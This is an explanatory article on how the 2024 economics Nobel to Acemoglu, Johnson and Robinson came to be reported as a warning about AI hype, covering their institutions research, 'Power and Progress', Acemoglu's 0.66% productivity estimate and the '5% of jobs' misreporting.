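# How the 2024 economics Nobel was reported as a warning that AI is overhyped

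## What the prize rewarded, and what "Power and Progress" argued in 2023

The economics Nobel, formally the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel, went in October 2024 to Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and James Robinson of the University of Chicago. They won for research on how institutions, meaning a society's political and economic rules, make countries rich or keep them poor. Yet many readers first heard of the winners that autumn as critics of artificial intelligence.

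The criticism came from work separate from the prize-winning research. Acemoglu and Johnson published *Power and Progress*, a book on technology and power, in 2023. In a 2024 paper, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

### The research on institutions

The official citation, in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* (2024), is "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". Institutions here include property rights, contract law, courts and public education, as well as the rules that decide who holds political power and what limits it. The laureates call institutions inclusive when they spread rights and opportunities across the population, and extractive when a narrow elite uses them to take resources and labour from everyone else. Institutions can be extractive even when some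 people's property rights are secure. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, gives the example of colonial Barbados, where English planters held their estates quite safely while the enslaved majority had no right even to their own labour.

The laureates studied why some countries are so much richer than others. The richest fifth of countries are now around 30 times richer than the poorest fifth, according to *They provided an explanation for why some countries are rich* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for general readers. Rich countries tend to have better institutions, but that alone doesn't prove that the institutions made them rich. Wealth might pay for good courts, or a third factor, such as climate, might produce both. The laureates needed places whose institutions differed for reasons unrelated to how rich those places would later become, and they found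 them in the European colonies.

The laureates' best-known evidence is the death rate among European settlers. Where malaria and yellow fever killed new arrivals, few Europeans stayed, and the colonisers set up or kept a system for extracting what they could. Where Europeans survived, they came in large numbers and wanted secure property and political rights for themselves. Both kinds of system tended to outlast independence, so the laureates could use old mortality figures as a stand-in for the kind of institutions a colony received. *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' technical survey of the work, reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of settler mortality is associated with 47% lower GDP per capita in 1995.

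This measures the effect of institutions only if settler deaths centuries ago affect today's incomes through institutions alone. Edward Glaeser and colleagues objected in 2004 that settlers also brought their skills and education. In 2012 David Albouy criticized the mortality data, which are sketchy for the eighteenth century. The Academy accepted much of this criticism. Its committee advised readers to take the exact estimate "with a grain of salt", but noted that the core results hold up without the African countries, the source of much of the disputed data.

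Those complaints apply less to the other main finding, which the laureates called the reversal of fortune. Among former colonies, the places that were richer in 1500 are now the poorer ones. The laureates measured early wealth by the share of people living in towns, and a share five percentage points higher in 1500 is associated with GDP per capita about a third lower in 1995. Mexico under the Aztecs, for example, was more urban than the land that became Canada and the United States. Colonisers could exploit the people of dense, prosperous places and settle in places that looked empty. The laureates found no such reversal in countries that Europeans never colonised, and none in the five centuries before 1500. The reversal is hard to explain by latitude, which did not change.

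If extractive institutions make a country poorer, why don't its rulers reform them and take a share of the gains? Acemoglu and Robinson's answer is the commitment problem: neither side can trust the other's promises. The Academy's survey contains a small model of it. People can put what they own to work in a formal sector, with return *A*, or in an informal one, with a lower return *B*. The elite can tax away all formal income but can seize only a share *θ* of informal income. Because the elite cannot bind itself to low taxes, everybody else works informally and keeps (1 − *θ*)*B*. A revolution would give them access to the better return, but the fighting would destroy part of the economy and leave only a fraction *μ* of it. They revolt when

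*μA* > (1 − *θ*)*B*.

An elite that expects this hands over power, because democracy is the only concession the population will believe. If the population would lose more than it gained by revolting, the elite stays in power, and the country loses the difference between *A* and *B* on everything the majority owns.

The Academy's press release, popular background and 55-page scientific background never mention AI. The nearest remark in the popular background is that ruling elites "can sometimes benefit from blocking new technology". The scientific background doesn't cite *Power and Progress*, but it does discuss Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 argument that Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialised late because their rulers kept out new industry, fearing it would loosen their grip on power. *Power and Progress* instead describes the damage elites do by promoting a new technology.

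### The "productivity bandwagon"

Acemoglu and Johnson wrote the book without Robinson. They argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology raises productivity, which raises wages, so that everyone gains without anybody having to arrange it. In *Rebalancing AI*, a magazine article adapted from the book, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) trace the mistake to the word "productivity". It usually means output per worker, but an employer deciding whether to hire cares about how much *one more* worker would add.

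Output per worker can rise without an increase in what one more worker would add. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 chairs with 100 workers, then buys robots and makes the same 1,000 with 50. Output per worker has doubled. But if the robots do most of the work, a fifty-first worker may add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise wages for the other fifty.

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. A task is one piece of work within a job, and most jobs contain many. Acemoglu and Johnson do not claim that automation always hurts workers. When it makes a product much cheaper, other industries can grow around it, as oil and steel did around the mass-produced car. But they criticize what they call so-so automation, and their usual example is the self-checkout till. Customers do the scanning that cashiers used to do, groceries get hardly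 any cheaper, and no new industry develops.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that two conditions spread the gains from technology. The first is new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before the technology arrived. Henry Ford's factories automated a great deal of work but also needed more designers, machine operators and clerks than anyone had employed before. Acemoglu and Johnson think automation and new tasks stayed roughly in balance for much of the twentieth century, until around 1970. Automation then continued at the same pace while new tasks slowed, above all for Americans without a four-year degree. The second condition is bargaining power. New tasks make employers want workers, but unions, labour law and votes settle how much of the gain those workers get.

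The book's main historical example is British textiles, which Johnson discussed with Nesterak in the interview *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*. Making cloth mainly involves spinning fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn. When machines took over spinning at the end of the eighteenth century, skilled weavers did well because yarn was plentiful and weaving still needed people. When machines later took over weaving too, those weavers and their children did badly. According to Johnson, most people who worked in the new factories during the first 80 to 100 years of industrialisation lived no better than their ancestors.

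The change came as industry broadened, and Johnson attributes much of it to the railways. A train could collect milk from a farm at four in the morning and have it in London in time for the market. Even the number of horses used in transport rose, because they were needed to cover the distance from the station. Many of the new jobs needed little schooling, and trade unions grew alongside them.

The economics blogger Noah Smith reads the period differently. In *Book review*, published on Noahpinion in February 2024, he cited estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that real wages rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820, and output per worker by about 16%. A 12% rise over fifty years is close to stagnation, so the book's description is roughly right, but its explanation is less convincing. If productivity hardly grew, wages had little room to rise, and slow growth explains most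 of the misery without automation. The weavers are still a good example of what a machine can do to one trade, but they are weaker evidence about the whole working population.

### Who chooses the technology

Acemoglu and Johnson's worry about power starts from the idea that technology has no fixed path. The same knowledge can be used to build software that helps a mechanic repair a car, a robot that makes workers unnecessary, or a system that watches them all day. In digital technology, they argue, a small number of founders, investors and executives who favor automation choose what gets built. Much AI research aims to match human performance across a wide range of mental tasks, and a system that does this is most obviously useful for replacing people.

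These few get to decide for everybody because of money and persuasion. Johnson described digital business to Nesterak as winner-take-all, and called this a paradox because the hackers who built the early personal computers had hoped to spread power around. The book defines power broadly, as the ability to get what one wants, and counts persuasion as a form of it. If an industry's leaders convince voters and politicians that its progress will benefit everyone, there seems to be no reason to interfere. If the gains then fail to spread, they go to the people who made the choice, who have more money and political influence when the next choice is made.

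Smith was baffled that the book put success in an open debate in the same category as slavery and feudalism, especially when, by the book's own account, a lot of persuasion comes down to luck. The political scientist Henry Farrell replied within a week, in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024). In the passage that New Savanna's *Power, Persuasion, and Influence in The Valley* (2024) quotes, Farrell grants that luck matters but argues that some kinds of people are systematically more likely to get a hearing, and that it is reasonable to call this an inequality of power. This seems right, and it is a better version of the claim than the book's own definition, because one could check who gets heard. It would be harder to establish how far being heard changes what governments do about technology.

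The harm to workers comes from automation and surveillance. Automation without new tasks moves people without degrees into low-paid work such as cleaning and food service. Surveillance may add a little to output, but Acemoglu and Johnson think its main function is to squeeze more effort out of workers. The harm to democracy comes from the concentration of wealth and influence, and from advertising. Brown and Mayor (2024), in *Insights from MIT's newest Nobel laureates on AI, labor, and more*, summarise Acemoglu and Johnson's argument that companies that depend on clicks have a reason to promote whatever holds attention, including divisive and harmful material.

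The remedies follow the diagnosis fairly closely. In Acemoglu and Johnson's magazine version there are five:

- Give people ownership of their data, and tax digital advertising. (In March 2024 they proposed a rate of 50% for companies with more than $500 million a year in digital ad revenue.)
- Tax the hiring of people and the purchase of equipment and software at equal rates. The US code now favours the software.
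- Give workers a voice in how AI develops, and restrict untested AI in hiring, firing and monitoring.
- Put public money into AI that works alongside human experts.
- Build up AI expertise inside government.

The book adds stronger unions, and subsidies for technologies that raise labour's share of what a business earns.

None of these is a plan for less AI. The two spent a few lines doubting the larger forecasts of the day, such as Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could raise world GDP by 7%, and they expected a smaller gain. Their main prediction was that AI on its current path would widen inequality inside rich countries, which could happen whether the growth forecasts were too high or too low.

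Smith's most serious objection is to the steering itself, because nobody knows in advance which inventions will help workers. Leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed. Smith thinks economists do no better. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment, but several later studies, from Canada, Spain, Japan and elsewhere, found that firms with more robots employed more people. He says a panel ruling on technologies that don't exist yet would be "throwing darts at a dartboard". He would rather raise workers' share afterwards, with wage subsidies and industry-wide bargaining.

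The best reply is that most of the five remedies need no such panel. Ending the tax code's preference for software over staff requires no forecast about any particular invention, and neither does giving workers a say. Even the subsidy for labour-friendly technology could wait until the technology is in use and its effects are visible. Smith's point does apply to research funding and to subsidies for *developing* a technology, because an official has to guess which project will complement people. Acemoglu and Johnson concede some of the difficulty in the book, writing that automation taxes are "currently not practical" because it is so hard to tell automation from other uses of digital tools.

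### How much the book owes to the prize-winning work

The prize-winning work does resemble "Power and Progress". In the framework that Acemoglu presented in Stockholm, formal rules give some people political power, and wealth gives some people informal power. Together, these two kinds of power determine the economic rules, which in turn determine who will be wealthy next. The book's argument about tech companies is nearly the same, with "the direction of technology" in place of "the economic rules". The Academy's survey also describes a "captured democracy", in which people vote but a small elite still controls the economic institutions. Its example is the American South after the Civil War, where slavery ended but the plantations and repressed labour continued.

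The laureates drew the connection themselves in December 2024, two months after the announcement. In his lecture, Acemoglu presented colonialism, the spread of industrial machinery and today's decisions about AI together as periods of disruption. Johnson did much the same in his, as MIT Sloan's *Drawing a line from colonialism to artificial intelligence* reports. At the banquet, Acemoglu (2024) spoke for himself, Johnson and Robinson, and warned that AI "promises to disrupt everything, everywhere, all at once".

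The book and the colonial papers rest on different evidence. The papers compare dozens of countries and use differences in settler deaths from disease to separate cause from effect. *Power and Progress* has nothing comparable. It draws on historical episodes and on models of tasks that Acemoglu developed with Restrepo, and its modern chapters mainly discuss who gains within rich democracies. Johnson's lecture slides, on the Nobel Prize (2024) website, list the book with works on Wall Street and American science policy, separately from the colonial papers. Settler mortality has no bearing on whether AI will replace workers or help them. A reader can therefore accept the prize-winning research and reject the book, as Smith did when reviewing it, crediting Acemoglu with the idea of inclusive and extractive institutions but concluding that *Power and Progress* "just fails to convince".

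## The 2024 paper behind the figure of 0.7 percent

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson gave only a few lines to how much AI might add to economic output. Acemoglu (2024) tried to estimate this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would add 1.5% a year to US productivity growth for a decade. McKinsey thought AI and other automation could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to yearly growth in advanced economies. Acemoglu's estimate was a total gain of 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital.

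People often quote the figure as 0.7% because the estimates in the first draft and the final paper both round to it. The first draft, from April 2024, gave 0.71%, and a blog post on the draft, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), quoted that number the same month. By May, when Acemoglu issued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research, the figure was 0.66%. *Economic Policy* had the final text online by early October 2024, days before the Nobel announcement, and printed it in 2025 with the figure unchanged. Economists still use the estimate. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) takes half of Acemoglu's central estimate as a deliberately cautious value for what AI adds to productivity.

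### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a technology makes some part of the economy's work cheaper, total productivity rises by the saving on that work times the work's share of the economy. Say payroll processing makes up 1% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10%. TFP then rises by 0.1%. For many tasks together:

TFP gain = GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on them.

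The formula leaves out how cheaper payroll changes prices and lets firms move staff to other work, but Hulten showed that these knock-on effects hardly matter for small changes. In a competitive economy, workers and machines are already roughly where they are worth most, so moving a few of them gains next to nothing. The formula is therefore a good approximation for a technology that changes a few per cent of the economy's work, but a poorer one for a technology that changes most of it.

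Nothing in the theorem makes the answer small. Large inputs would give a large result, so the argument is really about the inputs.

### The four inputs

Acemoglu's whole estimate fits on one line:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

The 0.20 is the share of US work exposed to AI, meaning work that AI could in principle do or speed up. It is based on data from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues used human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model to assess the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They found that a language model alone could make about 15% of tasks significantly faster at the same quality, and that extra software built on top would raise this to between 47% and 56%. Acemoglu got 20% by using a finer version of their data, which rates how much of each task AI might affect, counting only tasks rated above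 one half, and weighting occupations by their total pay.

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when this would happen or whether it would pay. To address that, Acemoglu took the 0.23 from *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024). They studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and asked when a firm would save money by using it in place of human vision. One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a camera that spotted spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. They estimate that a custom vision system costs about $1.8 million to build and $240,000 a year to maintain. Across the economy, they found that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks goes to tasks that would be worth automating.

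Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks. MIT Sloan rounded this to 5% of tasks, and headlines in October 2024 misstated it as 5% of jobs.

The 23% looks like the weakest of the four numbers. Acemoglu describes it as the share of vision work that firms could profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues calculated it using costs at the time, for single firms building their own systems. In their simulations, more than half of vision work would be worth automating from 2026 if system costs halved every year, but the share would still be under half in 2042 if costs fell by 10% a year. If one system could do each task for the entire country, the share would be 88% immediately, though they doubted that anyone could sign up so many firms.

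Acemoglu also applied the figure to all exposed tasks, most of which have little to do with images. In a footnote he concedes that this is "not an innocuous step" and that he had no other source. The step probably makes the estimate too low. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models carry over to new settings much better than vision models do, and a firm that subscribes to a general chatbot doesn't have to pay $1.8 million to build it.

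Later work by some of the same researchers doesn't settle the matter. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) allowed for AI doing part of a task while a person does the rest. They found only about 11% of pay for vision tasks worth automating for a single firm, but far more when firms share a system. They expect a considerably larger share once language models are included. In Acemoglu's calculation, 11% would cut the result to about 0.3%, and 88% would raise it to about 2.5%. Acemoglu himself tested a smaller change, to 30%, which gave roughly 0.9%.

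### The experiments behind the 27%

The 0.27 is the saving on labour costs where firms do use AI, and it is the average of two experiments from 2023.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang recruited people online from a range of white-collar occupations and gave them writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and short reports. Those who could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, finished 40% faster on average, and graders rated their work 18% better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a customer service provider that was giving its staff an AI tool that suggested replies. Staff with the tool resolved customers' problems about 14% faster, with no clear change in quality. The weaker workers gained most in both studies, and the best fifth of the customer service staff gained nothing.

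Acemoglu ignored the changes in quality, treated time saved as money saved, and took the midpoint of 40 and 14. Using only the customer service result would make the ten-year gain about 0.34%, and using only the writing result would make it about 0.98%. He left out of the main estimate a third experiment, in which programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster, but the task was narrow and Copilot's training suited it unusually well. Including this experiment raises the total to 0.89%.

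All three experiments tested early tools. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reruns Acemoglu's formula with results from newer models, already calls the two experiments used for the 27% figure "early studies". Acemoglu's calculation has no term for AI getting better at these tasks over the decade.

In this calculation AI saves only on labour, so the 27% has to be converted into a saving on total costs before it can go into Hulten's formula. Labour makes up about 53.5% of costs in the industries where exposed tasks are common, so the overall saving is 14.4%. That gives 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06% a year.

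### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu then argued that even this was too high, because the experiments had picked work that suits AI. He calls a task easy to learn if success can be measured reliably and the link between action and result is fairly simple, as in boiling an egg. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no clear measure of success, so an AI model has to learn mostly by copying what people do.

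To sort the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard, Acemoglu's research assistant labelled verbs ("count" and "transcribe" as easy, "advise" and "diagnose" as hard), broader categories of activity and a sample of 500 tasks. A machine-learning model trained on those labels classified the remaining tasks. It gave a 98% probability that keeping service records for equipment is easy, and about 10% for interviewing credit card applicants. Easy tasks made up 73% of exposed work, measured by total pay.

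There was no evidence on savings in hard tasks, because hardly anyone had used AI for them. Acemoglu assumed 7% of labour costs, half the customer service result, or about 3.7% of all costs. The sum becomes:

(3.3% × 14.4%) + (1.3% × 3.7%) ≈ 0.53%.

(With the rounded numbers shown here, the total comes to 0.52%.) The 7% is a guess, as Acemoglu more or less says, but the total doesn't depend much on it. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would be about 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the total would be back at 0.66%. Whether 23% is the right share of tasks matters far more than the distinction between easy and hard ones.

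In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu called the result disappointing but said, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years."

### Why the GDP figures are higher

TFP measures how much the economy produces with a given stock of machines, buildings and software. When it rises, investment becomes more profitable, so firms add to that stock and GDP grows by more than TFP. Acemoglu estimated the GDP gain in two ways. The simpler one assumes that the capital stock grows at the same rate as output. Capital receives 43% of income in the private business sector, so he divided the TFP gain by 1 − 0.43, which multiplies it by about 1.75. The other uses a fuller model, which he had built with Restrepo to study earlier automation, in which firms invest more.

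| Ten-year gain from AI | TFP | GDP, simple method | GDP, fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same savings on all exposed tasks | 0.66% | 1.16% | 1.56% |
| Smaller savings on hard tasks | 0.53% | 0.93% | 1.4% |

"About 0.7%" can be a fair summary of the paper's estimate for total factor productivity (TFP), and "about 1%" for output. The TFP figure is the better guide to whether people end up better off, because the output figure includes the effect of additional capital, and somebody has to consume less to pay for that capital.

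### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity: it can take over tasks, help people with tasks they still do, improve work that machines already do, and create new tasks. His figure covers the first two. He left out the third because generative AI affects different work from earlier robots and software.

He also left out scientific discovery. He mentioned protein structure prediction and the new crystal structures Google DeepMind found, and granted that AI could have "revolutionary effects" by changing how science works. But he thought such large advances were unlikely to matter within ten years. Nothing in the formula or the data supports that forecast.

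The estimate also leaves out factors that would lower it. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small firms, which do much of the work exposed to AI, tend to adopt slowly. Reorganising a business around a new technology is also expensive. Acemoglu cites research suggesting digital technologies can take twenty years or more to pay off.

Acemoglu concludes that 0.66% is "likely to be an upper bound", which is hard to accept as it stands. Slow adoption and the cost of reorganising could make the true figure lower, but scientific discovery and useful new tasks could make it higher, and he doesn't estimate their size. The 0.66% is better read as an estimate of what the AI of about 2023, with some additional software, would do for work that already existed. He warns repeatedly that accurate inputs were impossible to get and that readers should treat the results as suggestive.

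### New tasks that do harm

Acemoglu thinks that new tasks could raise wages and considerably increase productivity, but that AI research was not concentrating on them. He also points out that some new tasks, such as deepfakes, misleading advertising, addictive social media and cyberattacks, may be bad for society. They bring in money, so they can raise GDP while making people worse off.

His attempt to measure this uses a 2023 experiment in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students about TikTok and Instagram. On average, students would pay $53 a month to go on using a platform while everyone else was on it. They would also pay $19 a month to get everyone they knew off it, themselves included. Acemoglu reads this as $19 of harm for every $53 of revenue, or 36 cents on the dollar. He then supposes that harmful new tasks bring in 2% of US GDP, which is roughly the revenue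 of the big social media and search companies plus spending on cyberattacks and on defence against them. GDP appears to rise by 2%, while welfare falls by the equivalent of 0.72% of GDP. (The body of the published paper has 0.072%, a slip; the introduction has the right figure.)

A loss of 0.72% would be about as big as the entire productivity gain, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The estimate applies college students' answers about two apps to a whole class of businesses. The 2% also comes from comparing Alphabet and Meta's worldwide revenues with US GDP alone, and Acemoglu admits that much search advertising may not be manipulative. The 0.72% should therefore carry little weight, though the example does show that GDP can be a misleading measure of what AI is worth.

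### How small gains can go with harm to workers

It may seem odd to warn both that AI will do little for productivity and that it will hurt workers, since such an unimpressive technology seems unlikely to do much damage.

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks at $50,000 each, for $5 million a year. Software that can do the work of 40 of them costs $1.9 million a year. Those 40 clerks cost $2 million, so the insurer buys the software. It saves $100,000 a year, or 2% of its clerical costs, and 40 people lose their jobs.

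Now suppose the same software costs $200,000. The same 40 people lose their jobs, but the insurer saves $1.8 million, or 36%. Insurance can become noticeably cheaper, which leaves customers more to spend on other things, and some of that spending creates jobs. The number of clerks who lose their jobs depends on how much work the software can do, but productivity rises more the cheaper the software is compared with the clerks.

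Acemoglu calls these the displacement effect and the productivity effect. Automation lowers wages when the displacement effect is larger, so for a given amount of automation, workers do worse when the savings are small. The self-checkout till from *Power and Progress* is an example. Acemoglu sets out an important exception. If firms can keep buying more capital without driving up its cost, automation raises the average wage even when the savings are small, because capital earns no more than its usual return and the rest goes to labour. The 40 clerks could still be worse off, since only the average wage is sure to rise.

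Acemoglu's forecast for AI's effect on wages is fairly mild. He used the model he developed with Restrepo to estimate wage effects for 500 groups of American workers, divided by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. Exposure to AI was spread much more evenly across these groups than exposure to robots and earlier software had been. People who did not finish high school were the least exposed, and in the model their wages rose by about 1.3% over ten years. Acemoglu expected no large wage losses for the affected groups, although women with little education, especially white women born in the United States, were likely to lose somewhat.

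He also disputed the hope that AI would reduce inequality between workers by helping the less skilled most, as it had in the experiments. If AI lets less skilled workers do certain tasks faster, those tasks may need fewer people. The workers it helped can then end up poorer, because the price of their work falls and some of them have to compete for other jobs, which pushes down wages there.

His measure of wage inequality between groups rises only from 0.35 to 0.36. At least among workers, this is weak support for the book's prediction that AI on its current path would widen inequality. The effect on the split between wages and profits is clearer, because GDP grows substantially more than average wages in the estimate, so a larger share of national income goes to the owners of capital.

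## October 2024: how AI entered the news of the prize

On 2 October 2024, twelve days before the Academy announced the prize, Bloomberg published an interview with Acemoglu headlined "AI Can Only Do 5% of Jobs, Says MIT Economist Who Fears Crash". The interview had nothing to do with the Nobel, but a line from it about wasted money soon appeared in news of the prize. The interview's mistaken description of the 5% was still circulating in 2025.

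### "I'm not an AI pessimist"

Wittenstein (2024), in *MIT economist says AI can do only 5% of jobs*, reported that Acemoglu opened by saying "I'm not an AI pessimist". But he thought AI would take over or heavily assist only about 5% of work within ten years, far too little to justify what companies were spending. "A lot of money is going to get wasted," he said. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had together made more than $50 billion in capital investments in the second quarter of 2024, much of it for AI.

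Acemoglu saw three ways the AI boom could go. In the mildest, the hype cools slowly and firms settle on modest uses of the technology. In the second, the frenzy lasts another year or so, tech shares crash, and investors, executives and students lose faith in AI. In the third, the frenzy goes on for years. Companies cut jobs and spend hundreds of billions of dollars without knowing what they will do with AI, then scramble to rehire people when it disappoints. He expected some mixture of the second and third.

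His reasons, in the reprint by the South African news site TechCentral, were that language models were unreliable and lacked human judgement. They could do some work under supervision, such as coding, but "in most places they cannot". He called this a reality check for "where we are right now". This fairly describes the evidence, but it is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast because the models could improve.

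By early 2025, Acemoglu had changed his mind about the crash. In *No need to run from the robots*, an interview for the British magazine MoneyWeek, Partridge asked him whether AI might repeat the internet bust. Acemoglu thought a crash on the scale of 1999–2002 was unlikely because so many firms had now invested in AI that funding would continue. This is an odd reason, since wider investment would also mean that a fall in AI shares hurt more firms.

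### How 5% of tasks became 5% of jobs

In his 2024 paper, Acemoglu estimated that firms would find it worth using AI for 4.6% of tasks, weighted by pay. Bloomberg reported this figure as a share of jobs.

In an office of 20 people who each do 20 equally long tasks, AI could do 5% of the work in two ways. It could take over one task from each person, which would change all 20 jobs a little, and probably nobody would have to leave. Or it could take over everything that one person does, which would eliminate a whole job. A figure of 5% of tasks is compatible with either outcome, but "5% of jobs" suggests the second.

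The words "can only do" in Bloomberg's headline were a separate mistake. The 5% covers only work where using AI would be profitable, and Acemoglu estimated that AI could in principle do or speed up about 20% of work. So even with "tasks" in place of "jobs", the headline would have understated his estimate of what AI could do by a factor of four.

Shibu (2024) made the same error before Bloomberg did, writing in August in *AI Isn't 'Revolutionary Change,' and Its Benefits Are 'Exaggerated,' Says MIT Economist* that AI would affect less than 5% of human jobs. After the Bloomberg interview, other outlets quickly repeated the error. *AI can do just 5% of jobs, MIT professor warns*, in Becker's Hospital Review, passed it on to hospital managers. NewsNation (2024) opened its story by calling AI "likely only able to perform 5% of all jobs", and mentioned only in the next sentence that the figure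 included jobs AI would merely help with.

Acemoglu's colleagues at the MIT research centre he co-directs repeated the claim too. Their notice of the interview, *AI Can Only Do 5% of Jobs* (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2024), presents 5% as his estimate of the share of jobs that AI will heavily affect.

HCAMag's *Nobel laureate says AI will take over only 5% of jobs*, written for human resources managers, repeated the error in 2025. It compared the 5% with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) finding that nearly 40% of jobs worldwide would be exposed to AI. The IMF counted jobs that AI might affect, while Acemoglu counted tasks that firms would find it profitable to hand over to AI or speed up with it. His 20% figure is more comparable to the IMF's, but it is still a share of tasks, and in only one country.

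In July 2025, Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* also had "5% of jobs" in its headline, although its quotations from Acemoglu didn't support that claim. He explained that he had derived the 5% from a share of the economy. He also said he didn't expect any existing occupation to disappear within five or ten years, which is hard to reconcile with AI taking over one job in twenty.

Acemoglu is partly to blame. When he spoke to Partridge, he began with 5% of the economy, then challenged critics to show why AI would affect "more workers than the 5%". A December 2024 MIT article described the estimate as depending on how many jobs AI affects, but it also quoted Acemoglu's better shorthand, "about 5 percent of the economy". That phrase is no longer than the wrong version, and it is accurate enough for a newspaper because the paper weights tasks by pay.

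### The news on 14 October

The big news agencies reported the prize as an award for work on institutions and inequality. *Nobel economics prize goes to 3 economists* (2024), an Associated Press story run by the Florida television station Local 10, began with the finding that freer societies are more likely to prosper. It discussed democracy, China and the border city of Nogales before mentioning AI, in a remark by Johnson.

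Reuters did not mention AI. Its early report, published by Daily Maverick as *Nobel economics prize goes to researchers of prosperity* (2024), had one sentence on *Power and Progress*, describing it as a recent book on how some technologies had created more jobs and spread more wealth than others. A longer version, published by Cyprus Mail as *Nobel economics prize goes to inequality researchers* (2024), put that sentence under its own heading, "Technology through the ages", but added nothing to it.

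AFP, the French news agency, mentioned AI only to say that the physics and chemistry prizes had honoured work in that field. Its story, published in The Peninsula as *Trio wins economics Nobel for work on wealth inequality* (2024), described the economics prize entirely in terms of colonial history and institutions.

Rolander (2024), in Bloomberg's *Nobel Prize goes to economists studying Europe's colonial legacy*, led with the effects of empire on growth. Further down, Rolander recalled that Acemoglu had told Bloomberg earlier that month that AI was unlikely to live up to its hype, and repeated the line about wasted money. The report was accurate and did not present the hype remark as a reason for the award, but it put the remark and the prize in the same story on the first day.

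### What Johnson said about AI

Johnson talked about AI in at least four of the interviews he gave on the day of the announcement, but his message was not that it was overhyped. He told WBZ, the Boston station quoted in CBS News' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology professors share Nobel Prize in economics* (2024), that people were "both too optimistic and too pessimistic". The rest of the sentence is somewhat unclear, but he seems to have meant that people overrate what AI can do and overlook the damage it could still cause. He said it could "wipe out" jobs in the middle of the range of skill, education and income, after four hard decades for the middle class.

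Johnson told the Associated Press that "AI could go either way". It might make educated people more skilled and better paid, or it might be another wave of automation that pushes what remains of the middle to the bottom. Either effect would be large, so his worry differs from Acemoglu's in the Bloomberg interview, which was that companies would spend heavily and get little back.

Johnson gave his longest answers to the public radio programme Marketplace. In *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on AI and the workforce* (Brancaccio, Rosas and Schroeder, 2024), Brancaccio asked straight away whether AI was an "emerging institution". Johnson was not sure it was, but thought it was central to whether institutions deliver prosperity for most people. "I don't think you can stop technology," he said. He wanted to redirect it towards people with less education and away from enriching a few people who already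 run very big tech companies.

His examples included software that helps electricians work faster and more safely on clean energy systems, and software that helps people in construction manage their workload. When asked about systems that train people in a new skill, he called those a very good example too. He thought the tech industry could make money more easily from digital advertising. His slogan for the research programme was "More good jobs". He said good jobs did eventually follow the first British factories, but 60 years later, and that nobody should offer workers that timetable today.

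Brancaccio raised AI in his interview, but Johnson brought it up himself on the television programme PBS NewsHour. In *Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson on what causes prosperity gaps between nations*, Bennett asked about institutions in a time of populism and authoritarianism. Johnson answered that democracies had failed to share prosperity for four decades, then described AI as a major new challenge for the middle class and an opportunity nobody had yet grasped.

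Shortly after the announcement, Acemoglu also talked about AI in a call with Adam Smith, who interviews new laureates for the Nobel Prize. According to the summary in Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions* (2024), he discussed poverty, democracy and his fear that misuse of AI could produce a two-tier society. At that day's press conference, Brown and Mayor reported, he acknowledged "the age of AI" but said that human ingenuity and productivity were still key to whether countries flourish.

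The two men's warnings conflict somewhat. If AI affects only about 5% of tasks in ten years, it can hardly wipe out the middle class in that time. But Johnson was describing what *could* happen, and he set no date. Acemoglu told Partridge a few months later that AI was less likely than industrial robots to create a large, visible group of losers, because the affected tasks were spread over many places and occupations. Bloomberg went further and called the 5% "good news for workers". Acemoglu's wage estimates partly support that description, but his argument about automation that saves little does not.

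Robinson, the third laureate, took no part in this, so a headline about what "the Nobel economists" think of AI would describe the views of only two of them. Robinson spoke to the Associated Press about whether China could stay prosperous under a repressive government, and about Donald Trump's refusal to accept the result of the 2020 election.

### Explainers and old interviews

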